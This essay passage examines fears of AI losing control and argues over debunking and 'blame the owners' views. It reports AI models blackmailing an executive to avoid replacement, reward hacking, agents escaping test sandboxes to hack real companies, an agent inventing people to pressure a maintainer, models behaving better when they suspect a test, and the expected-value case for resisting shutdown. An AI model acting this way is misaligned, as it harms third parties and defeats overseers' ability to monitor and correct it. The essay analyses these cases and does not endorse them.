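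Hou and colleagues asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading. Average agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme, so the useful comparison is between groups. All five began at about 3.2. Afterwards, readers of warnings averaged 3.07, readers of articles about language models about 2.85, and readers of articles about recommendation systems about 2.5. The choice of technology made more than ten times as much difference as the choice of wording. One likely reason is that the language-model articles explained how little researchers understand such models, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands.

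This result counts against the simplest version of the projection theory, that talk of machines "thinking" frightens people. It also fits the experiments on the imaginary assistant Corion, where perceived threat rose slightly when researchers changed what the machine could do, not just the words used to describe it. But a single reading session can't undo or reproduce the effect of years of films and conversations with chatbots. The humanlike articles also didn't mention hatred or ambition, the traits that matter most to the debunking argument.

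Another result hints that the influence may run the other way, with worry making people think of machines as agents. People who read the warnings used more humanlike language when they later described a chatbot conversation in their own words. But they may only have been copying the warnings, which the researchers had left in their original wording.

### Fiction as a cause of the fear and of the danger

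Several sceptics blame science fiction for the fear. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" in his interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He says people worry about it mainly because films and the entertainment industry have bombarded them with it for years, and he ranks it with the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that runaway robots are a staple of entertainment. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the AI industry of exploiting the long tradition of such stories to make its products seem awesome.

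The debunking argument may well explain why the idea is so familiar, but a belief with a bad origin can still be true. The argument leaves open whether machines are dangerous, which depends on how they work and what they do.

The argument that people project human traits onto machines can also be made against trust in them. People trust a robot with a childlike face partly because of the face, and a company that profits from machines has reason to encourage that trust. A person who tells a human employee to cut costs can count on the employee to understand that this doesn't permit harming people. Anyone who expects the same of a machine is projecting human decency onto it, and that mistake could be more dangerous than projecting human spite.

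The third premise was true of the machines that Čapek's audience knew, and it is true of a robot vacuum, but it is less clearly true of language models. They have no ancestors who fought for rank, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. To continue a story about a jealous king, a model has to capture something of how jealous people behave. It can therefore learn the pattern of a human motive without having evolved the motive. Mounk also mentions the suggestion that models learn from science fiction about AI how an AI is supposed to act. Čapek partly anticipated this by having Helena give Radius a place in the library so that he could read everything.

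In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, a conversation with Mounk, the writer Robert Wright argues that training a language model is as much like evolution as like learning, and that the resulting model performs the core functions of a human mind. If so, Pinker can't rely only on machines' lack of an evolutionary past. But a process that resembles evolution needn't produce rivalry. Natural selection favoured people who outcompeted their neighbours for food and mates, while much of a language model's training favours whatever predicts the next word.

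Human writing also contains much patience, kindness and obedience, and developers train their models further to behave well. So the fact that models learn from people doesn't show that they will rebel. But it does weaken the debunking argument, which works only if the causes of the fear are unconnected to the danger. If stories about rebellious machines frighten people and also teach machines to rebel, the fear and the danger share a cause. How much such stories influence models has to be tested by experiment. Neither Kaplan's confidence nor the suggestion reported by Mounk can settle it.

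### Dangers without human motives

The debunking argument works against some fears. Anyone who expects a machine to take revenge or enjoy ruling people needs evidence that it has something like those motives. It isn't enough that a person in its position would have them. Even for language models, being able to write convincingly about revenge is weak evidence of a lasting desire for it.

However, most of the scenarios that Pinker attacks don't depend on such motives. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with an ending from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are "too much of an impediment". Pinker singles out as preposterous a thought experiment in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips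 because it wants raw materials. Neither AI has a grudge against people. Both stories may be far-fetched, but showing that machines lack a lust for domination doesn't refute them. Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that the reasoning behind such stories requires only "competence aimed at a goal".

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), of dismissing the question of whether machines really want anything while making an argument that only makes sense if they do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how readers define the word. The essay replies that the answer affects what a machine can be expected to do. That is a reasonable challenge to predictions that an AI will pursue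 one aim for years, in every situation, against all resistance, which Stockfish never does. But Stockfish beats people at chess whether or not it "wants" to, so a lack of real wants doesn't by itself make a machine harmless to people in its way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also fear machines for a reason that is nearly the opposite of projection. They expect advanced AI to have aims quite unlike human ones, and think this would make it deadly. Carlsmith (2025) disagrees in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he argues that a machine with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, a machine can be unlike people without being dangerous for that reason.

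## Whether a machine can be dangerous when nobody means harm

A machine with no grudge and no wish to rule could still be dangerous if it did harmful things that nobody asked it to do. Many people doubt that this could happen. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes their reasoning. They argue that nobody worries about a Roomba "going rogue and murdering people", because such an impulse would have nowhere to come from. AI companies also train their systems to do what people ask, so they see no reason to expect harm that nobody requested.

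Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks this reasoning fails because making an AI model is more like "growing" something than "building" it. Training strengthens whatever raises a model's score, and flattering users or tampering with a test may raise it as easily as honest work. Amodei lists results that no company wanted, including obsessions, laziness, deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software that runs a task.

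He isn't neutral, since Anthropic sells the kind of system he describes, and critics accuse the industry of using frightening stories to make its products seem powerful. But some of his examples are faults in Anthropic's own models, and there is older evidence from elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that was learning to play a boat-racing game. It learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. It did this because the targets earned points, under a scoring rule that didn't quite match what its designers wanted.

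### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this kind of mismatch in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that plans a war by learning to win war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

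Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. The broom does exactly what he told it to do, without any ill will toward him.

The apprentice is in danger because he gave the broom an order with no limit and can't interrupt it. Either problem alone would have caused him minor trouble at most. Wiener thought machines would become harder to interrupt as they became faster, because people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. According to the subtitle of his article, learning machines may develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers", which Wiener had already seen in programs that played draughts.

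The agent that falsifies the lender's records is a modern case of the same problem. Three altered accounts a day are a nuisance if someone checks the books every evening, but if the agent alters a million overnight, the lender may never work out who owes what.

### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

The natural remedy for a machine with the wrong purpose is to switch it off. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable machine might have a reason to prevent this, almost whatever its purpose was. A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is off, so he expected it to resist unless its designers took special precautions. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot sent out for coffee, which can't fetch it while switched off. Either robot could resist simply because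 it has to stay on to finish its job, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own survival.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 points on the scale that guides a machine's choices, and that there is a 30% chance someone will stop the machine first. If it leaves that risk in place, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it can remove the risk by giving up 1 point, the expected value is 10 − 1 = 9. A machine that picks the option with the higher expected value will therefore remove the risk. The result is the same for curing a disease as for collecting loans, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the task is.

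But the calculation assumes the attempt to remove the risk always works. Suppose instead that people catch half of such attempts and stop the machine before it finishes.

| What the machine does | Chance of finishing | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the risk of being stopped | 70% | 0 | 7 |
| Removes the risk, with certain success | 100% | 1 | 9 |
| Tries to remove the risk, but people catch half of all attempts | 50% | 1 | 4 |

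With these numbers, interfering is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. That is a good reason to watch machines closely. It also means a machine that behaves well because it would probably get caught might behave differently once it gets better at avoiding detection.

The argument requires a machine that chooses its actions by comparing how well they serve a goal. The machine must also take into account that someone might stop it, and have some way of preventing that. Finally, its goal must give less weight to obedience than to the benefit of interfering. The Roomba's software compares routes across a floor, but it has no information about its owner's intentions and no way to guard its own switch.

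Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines whose goal is to satisfy people's wishes, but which are uncertain what those wishes are. An attempt to switch off such a machine gives it evidence about what people want. Suppose the machine estimates a 70% chance that its task is worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance that the task would do damage worth −20, and the user would stop it only in the second case. If the machine leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the switch, at a loss of 1, the expected value is (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) − 1 = 0. With this goal, the 30% chance of being stopped helps the machine meet its goal, because the user would stop it only to prevent damage.

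This works only if users can tell when to stop the machine and the machine aims at what they want. The second condition is the difficult one because companies can't write that aim directly into a model. They have to train the model to have it and then find out whether the training worked.

### Whether real models are so single-minded

Some people take the argument much further and conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will almost inevitably take control from humans. They expect that companies will train models on a huge variety of tasks and that gaining power will help with many of them, so models will learn to seek power whatever the task.

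Amodei rejects that conclusion. He says its proponents treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such tidy arguments are wrong. He objects to the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal and derives everything else from it. According to him, Anthropic's research has found that models pick up many humanlike motives and characters from human writing, and that later training seems to select among these more than it installs a new goal. A model that has learned the character of a conscientious assistant might not resist being switched off, for the same reason that most employees don't refuse to leave when they are dismissed.

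Amodei doesn't find this very reassuring, however, because training could also select a bad character. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, take a moral idea so far that it justifies killing people, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. It might also seek power because of its personality, without having calculated that power would be useful. He thinks that a capable, persistent and poorly controlled system is dangerous even if nobody can predict which of these problems will occur.

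His objection is strong against anyone who claims that disaster is certain, but weaker against the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on a lifelong obsession. A model with mixed motives could still give one long task too much weight for an afternoon. How often models do this needs to be tested by experiment.

### The blackmail tests

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would do something harmful to avoid being replaced. They put a model in charge of the email at an invented company and gave it a business goal, but didn't instruct it to protect itself. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was going to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from OpenAI and xAI did so in 80%.

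Critics call such tests contrived. The story included a threat, a secret and a deadline, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Language models have learned from many thrillers, so the model may have followed a familiar plot. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It likens research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and neglected proper comparisons.

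The blackmail study contains some evidence that the models weren't just playing along. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those where it wrote that the situation was probably a test. If it had been acting out an obvious fiction, the opposite pattern would have been more likely. This evidence isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

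Amodei replies to the critics that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. In one experiment he cites, which used Anthropic's real training environments, researchers told Claude not to cheat but unintentionally set a trap by training it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

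That is a fair answer to the claim that the tests have no bearing on real systems, but the 96% is not an estimate of how often models blackmail people in offices. The tests also can't distinguish Omohundro's explanation from Amodei's, because a machine that calculated the value of staying on could send the executive the same email as one that had learned to act like a cornered villain.

### Agents that attacked real systems

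In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. Until then, sceptics could point out that the victims in the best-known tests were imaginary.

OpenAI had been testing how well several models, which had fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online, exchanged unauthorised messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this mainly to find answers to the test. OpenAI describes this as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

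The test was extremely hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they had been told to find, because they had read about a version of the test that also checked how the answer was obtained. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

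Wiener's argument fits this case well, because the agents pursued a passing grade when OpenAI wanted to measure an ability. The case also gives Omohundro some support, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But other agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Their refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that every capable system will seek power, and it fits Amodei's picture of models with mixed motives.

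Some of the evidence comes from outside OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their report also describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models to attack fictional targets and that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The four incidents turned out quite differently:

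- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious piece of software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
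- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, showed no sign of trying to cheat on their tests.

Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it mostly withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model had mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuit of the task. It found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond the assigned task.

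A third set of incidents came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* says it ran a security challenge 122 times in July with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer or another reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It hadn't told them to deceive anyone, but it hadn't told them not to either.

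There may be other cases. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, something the company had not disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

Some observers think the talk of rogue machines is misleading. Andrew Yoon, who works for the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms* (2026) that Anthropic had "built a really bad jail". He blames competition, which pushes companies to cut corners. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But OpenAI's agents had to get past existing controls. And while poor isolation explains how a machine could get out, it doesn't explain why the machine then attacked strangers.

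The testers' request for attacks of some kind also matters. The agents were like a locksmith hired to test one house's locks who breaks into the house next door. Nobody meant the neighbours harm, but an agent asked to answer letters would have had to stray much further from its task to do the same.

### How often agents overstep

All these incidents are misalignment, but it is less clear whether the agents had goals of their own. Passing a test by any means is arguably an aim that nobody meant them to have, but it is a slight distortion of the assigned task, not a separate project. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes a similar assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which used unwanted means to do tasks that users had set. Transformer comments that researchers have worried about this for decades. A more powerful system with the same habit,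 told to solve the climate crisis, might consider removing the people who cause it.

Some models behave this way much more often than others. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35, and the other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs.

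Anthropic published a larger comparison in November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (an enclosed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used files or credentials from outside it.

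| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate of this misbehaviour fell from 39% in Mythos 5 to 3.1% in Mythos 5.2, even though Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model. This is a reason not to be fatalistic, since developers can apparently train much of the misbehaviour away.

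Neither figure is a rate for everyday use. The scenarios gave the models a reason to leave, since most of the tasks were impossible otherwise, and the models lacked the protections that customers' versions have. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with, and found that these protections could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

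Some of the improvement could also depend on the model suspecting that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic admits that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Amodei describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated, and it behaved worse. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published rates how much of the improvement this explains.

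Anthropic still rates the risk of dangerous behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But in an August risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low to low, because the incidents had made it less certain. It repeated this explanation when it released Mythos 5.1.

A low rate can also add up. If agents overstepped once in 100,000 tasks and people gave them ten million tasks a day, there would be 100 cases a day. Most would presumably be trivial, like most human errors, so how much the rate mattered would depend on the few that weren't.

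### What the vacuum lacks

A robot vacuum can have the wrong purpose too. Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook describes one that earns points for the dirt it picks up. It could maximise its score by repeatedly emptying its bin on the carpet and cleaning up again. The result would be a dusty carpet and a flat battery. This is the same kind of mismatch as in the Hugging Face incident, so something else must explain the difference in danger.

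OpenAI's agents differed from the vacuum partly in their reach. The vacuum affects one floor, while the agents affected companies whose staff didn't know a test was going on. The agents were also more capable. A closed door stops a vacuum, but the agents got through barriers by finding weaknesses that OpenAI didn't know it had.

The models were also persistent. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work, much of it after the model should have reported that the task was impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report this, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards riskier methods. But companies want persistence, because customers pay for agents that keep going when a task is hard, so training has to teach a model to distinguish obstacles it should work through from limits at which it should stop.

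Finally, the agents were harder to correct than a vacuum, which anyone can pick up. One team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people handling security in early July didn't know what these meant, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had attacked real systems in January. When its researchers tested a monitoring program on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the program missed the attack because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The researchers also looked for a single cause in the model's training and didn't find one.

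None of this amounted to permanent loss of control. AISI shut down its agents within about an hour of the first alarm, and OpenAI and Anthropic could still switch off and retrain theirs. The failure was in noticing the behaviour, which people had to do before they could stop it.

Reach, capability, persistence and difficulty of correction are dangerous mainly in combination. A chess program is capable and persistent, but it can affect only the game. The Morris worm had reach and was hard to stop, but it could do little except copy itself. An AI agent can have all four properties without feeling anything or wishing anyone ill, and engineers can measure each of them without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

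Of the four, reach is probably the easiest to limit, and both companies have since tightened the isolation of their tests. Limiting reach is harder to accept outside the laboratory. The lender's agent can't collect a loan without access to the accounts and a way to write to the borrowers, and it would need those same powers to harm them.

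## Whether the real danger is the people who use machines

The lender's agent can get into the accounts only because the lender let it in. OpenAI built the agents that broke into Hugging Face, chose the test they were trying to pass and failed to keep them off the internet. Many writers conclude from cases like these that anyone who is afraid of a machine should be afraid of the people behind it instead. Their argument goes roughly like this:

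1. A machine affects the world only because people build it, connect it to other things and keep it running.
2. So whenever a machine does harm, people made decisions that allowed it to.
3. It makes sense to fear whoever could have decided otherwise, and only people could have.
4. So fear of machines is misplaced fear of people.

Someone can accept this argument about where the danger comes from and still be very worried about AI.

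### The people behind the program

In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that machines act only through people. They distinguish an AI program, which is code, from an AI system, which is the code together with the people and institutions that give it effect. A trading program does nothing until someone connects it to a stock exchange, and the exchange exists only because people want to make money and companies have shares to sell. Johnson and Verdicchio call forgetting this "sociotechnical blindness". They find it in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI that plans in secret and then strikes against humanity. They compare this to imagining that trading bots could keep a global stock exchange going after everyone had lost interest in money.

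A machine can depend on people without doing what they want, though stories about AI taking over do tend to leave out the power stations, repair crews and customers. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software but missed one of its servers, which still held old code. That server sent the market millions of orders that nobody at the firm wanted, and Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. Stuart Russell warned in November 2026 that AI agents could slip out of control in financial markets too, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. Samuel Butler also expected machines to become the masters even though they would still need human hands.

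Johnson and Verdicchio also blame confusion between human autonomy and machine autonomy. They accuse Omohundro of this confusion because he writes about a chess robot's "drive" to protect itself, and they ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?"

The complaint about "drive" applies to Omohundro's wording more than to his reasoning, since a machine that only compares the expected value of its options can have a reason to keep itself running. The question about the knife is stronger. A robot can't stab anyone unless somebody has given it a hand, sensors and aiming software, or at least the means to acquire those skills. For AI agents, though, "the means to acquire those skills" is a broad category. OpenAI had given its agents the means to hack, but it hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face.

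They also complain that futurists predict the outcome but skip the many decisions that investors, designers and users would have to make to reach it. This is a good answer to anyone who calls disaster inevitable, but a long series of human decisions can lead to a result that nobody chose. In Butler's letter, machines gain supremacy as each person buys a better one, without anyone choosing to hand it over.

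### Capitalism and the owners of AI

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up wanting the whole world to be strawberry fields. Chiang said this AI sounded more like a technology company than a machine. In his view, billionaires have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thought they assume that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because they behave that way themselves.

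This is another debunking argument, based on the motives of capitalists rather than those of humans in general. Scott Alexander attacked it in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star is no reason to think nobody will ever build one. He also disputed the history, since Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the theory before Silicon Valley's billionaires adopted it. Some of his readers objected that Chiang was criticising capitalism and wasn't trying to prove AI safe, which seems a fair description of much of Chiang's essay.

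If anything, the similarity between companies and AI is a reason to worry more about AI. Alexander points out that the people at Facebook know that others value time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. If an organisation made up of ordinary people can maximise a number and ignore what its members care about, a machine with no people in it could presumably do the same.

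Chiang made a more careful claim in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in the blog post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. He said that most fears of technology are fears of "how capitalism will use technology against us", and asked how much anyone would fear a new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income.

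In Chiang's example, people would probably worry much less about losing their jobs, which is a large share of what they now say about AI. But if a Danish company had trained its agents as OpenAI did, those agents would also have broken into other people's computers. Denmark has private companies that compete for profit too, so the example removes poverty and insecurity but leaves much of capitalism in place. Chiang grants that not all technology would become benign in such a world.

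In Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* (2024), the media scholar Joseph Jones cites actual cases of insurers monitoring patients' sleep apnoea machines to deny coverage for improper use, and of period-tracking apps sharing their users' data with Facebook. These machines do what their owners want, so better engineering wouldn't help the patients. Jones is right about such cases. But he also writes that even AI's developers don't know exactly how it works and so can't tell people what they are consenting to. If so, replacing bad owners with good ones wouldn't be enough, because the good ones wouldn't know how it works either.

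Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines* argues more generally that somebody has to choose what an AI system will maximise, and that in a capitalist society this is usually whoever owns the data, the computers and the energy. That is true, and it explains why Meta's software pursues clicks, but not why pursuing clicks kept job ads from women, a result nobody at Meta needed to choose.

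Talk about machines can also shield their owners from blame, which is a practical reason to keep the owners in view. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) cites evidence that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person, and that people seem to place little blame on the algorithm's creators. Hou and colleagues' participants, however, held users and developers more responsible than the AI system.

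### Whom to blame and what to fear

Suppose a tiger escapes from a private zoo because the owner left a gate unlocked. The owner is to blame, but anyone who meets the tiger should still get away from it, and knowing the owner is kind won't help them predict what it will do.

The claim that we should fear whoever could have decided otherwise has one main difficulty. It confuses who is responsible for a harm with how the harm happens. Sometimes the two questions have the same answer. If a man sets his dog on a neighbour, his wishes explain the attack and predict whom the dog will bite. But when a machine harms people nobody meant to harm, its owner's wishes don't predict who the victims will be.

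Johnson and Verdicchio come close to admitting this. They conclude that people should direct their anxiety at those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it is ready, but they add that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control" and that switching it off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it. These claims are compatible, just as a zoo owner can be responsible for a tiger that is itself dangerous.

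The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. With an ordinary machine, the maker is responsible for a bad design and the operator for careless use. But a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and then it would be unfair to hold either responsible. The machine can't be held responsible either, which leaves what Matthias called a responsibility gap. If he is right, a machine can sometimes cause harm for which none of the people behind it are to blame.

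The usual reply is that makers remain responsible because they release a machine they know they can't predict. Similarly, many legal systems make a tiger's owner pay for injuries it causes, even if he took every precaution. Johnson argued in 2015 that people decide who will be responsible for a new machine as they develop it, and can refuse to accept one for which nobody will be, so the gap in responsibility isn't built into the technology.

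The reply works well for compensation but less well for blame, because a company might test a machine thoroughly, release it in good faith and still owe victims money without having done anything shameful. Even if every harm has someone who must answer for it, that doesn't make the fear misplaced, just as having an owner doesn't make the tiger safer. Making companies pay can reduce the danger only by changing what they do beforehand, and a company may take less care if the worst harm it could do would cost far more than it could pay.

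### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on blame. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to earlier inventions that changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They expect companies to keep people in charge mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

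They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. No measurement will reveal the chance of a nuclear war in this way.

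Their main argument concerns a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible". If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a machine important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that lacks common sense should fail long before it can do much damage. A machine might also behave well only until it gained power, but they consider this an engineering problem, which developers can work on partly by examining the machine's internals. They are more concerned about inequality, mass surveillance and job losses, which come from "people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests".

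The events of July 2026 only partly supported this argument. OpenAI's agents did fail before the company had given them important work, but they failed during the test, and the test harmed Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI called the incident a warning for the whole world, and that it revived an old disagreement over whether to rely on better-aligned agents or on stronger outside controls.

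Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They admit that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI, as opposed to selling it, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. But they think the incidents support their view that problems become visible early, because the agents were bad at covering their tracks and came to public notice while still far from doing serious harm. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show whether the essay is right.

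In the update, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend better control for companies and consumers who mean no harm. By control they mean measures outside the model, such as isolating it. They write that neither control nor alignment helps against malicious users, and that society needs other defences. So although they think the greater danger lies in what people do with AI, they still treat an agent that misbehaves as a separate problem from a person who misuses one.

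### Four ways people cause harm

"The people who use machines" is a vague phrase, because people can cause harm through a machine in at least four ways. The lender and its agent can illustrate all of them:

- *Misuse.* A clerk has the agent send repayments to his own account.
- *Harmful intended use.* The lender has the agent hound borrowers day and night.
- *Negligence.* The lender lets the agent alter its records, and nobody checks them.
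- *Structural harm.* A borrower owes money to five lenders and can pay only one. Each lender's agent phones a little more often than the others so as to be paid first, until the borrower is getting forty calls a day, which none of the lenders wanted.

Writers who say the danger is people seem to mean misuse, but most of their best examples are of something else. Only the clerk is a villain in the ordinary sense. Jones's insurers are an example of intended use that causes harm, and OpenAI's weak isolation was at least partly negligence.

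Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural harm. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a system failed or a person did something wrong, rather than on the pressures that made that step likely. In the case of the five lenders, looking for the worst caller would miss the problem, because any lender that stopped phoning would lose money to the other four.

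Amodei divides the risks differently. He imagines a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile aims of its own. If it simply follows instructions, terrorists might use it to destroy things, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. If it is peaceful and takes part in the world economy, it might still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth. So much new technology in so short a time might also destabilise the world indirectly. Amodei does not list negligence separately, though it could make any of these risks worse.

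One might try to settle whether people or machines are the greater danger by counting risks. The largest collection is MIT's *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. According to MIT Sloan, the first version, in 2024, attributed 51% of its risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. It classed 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and the rest were unclear or had some other cause.

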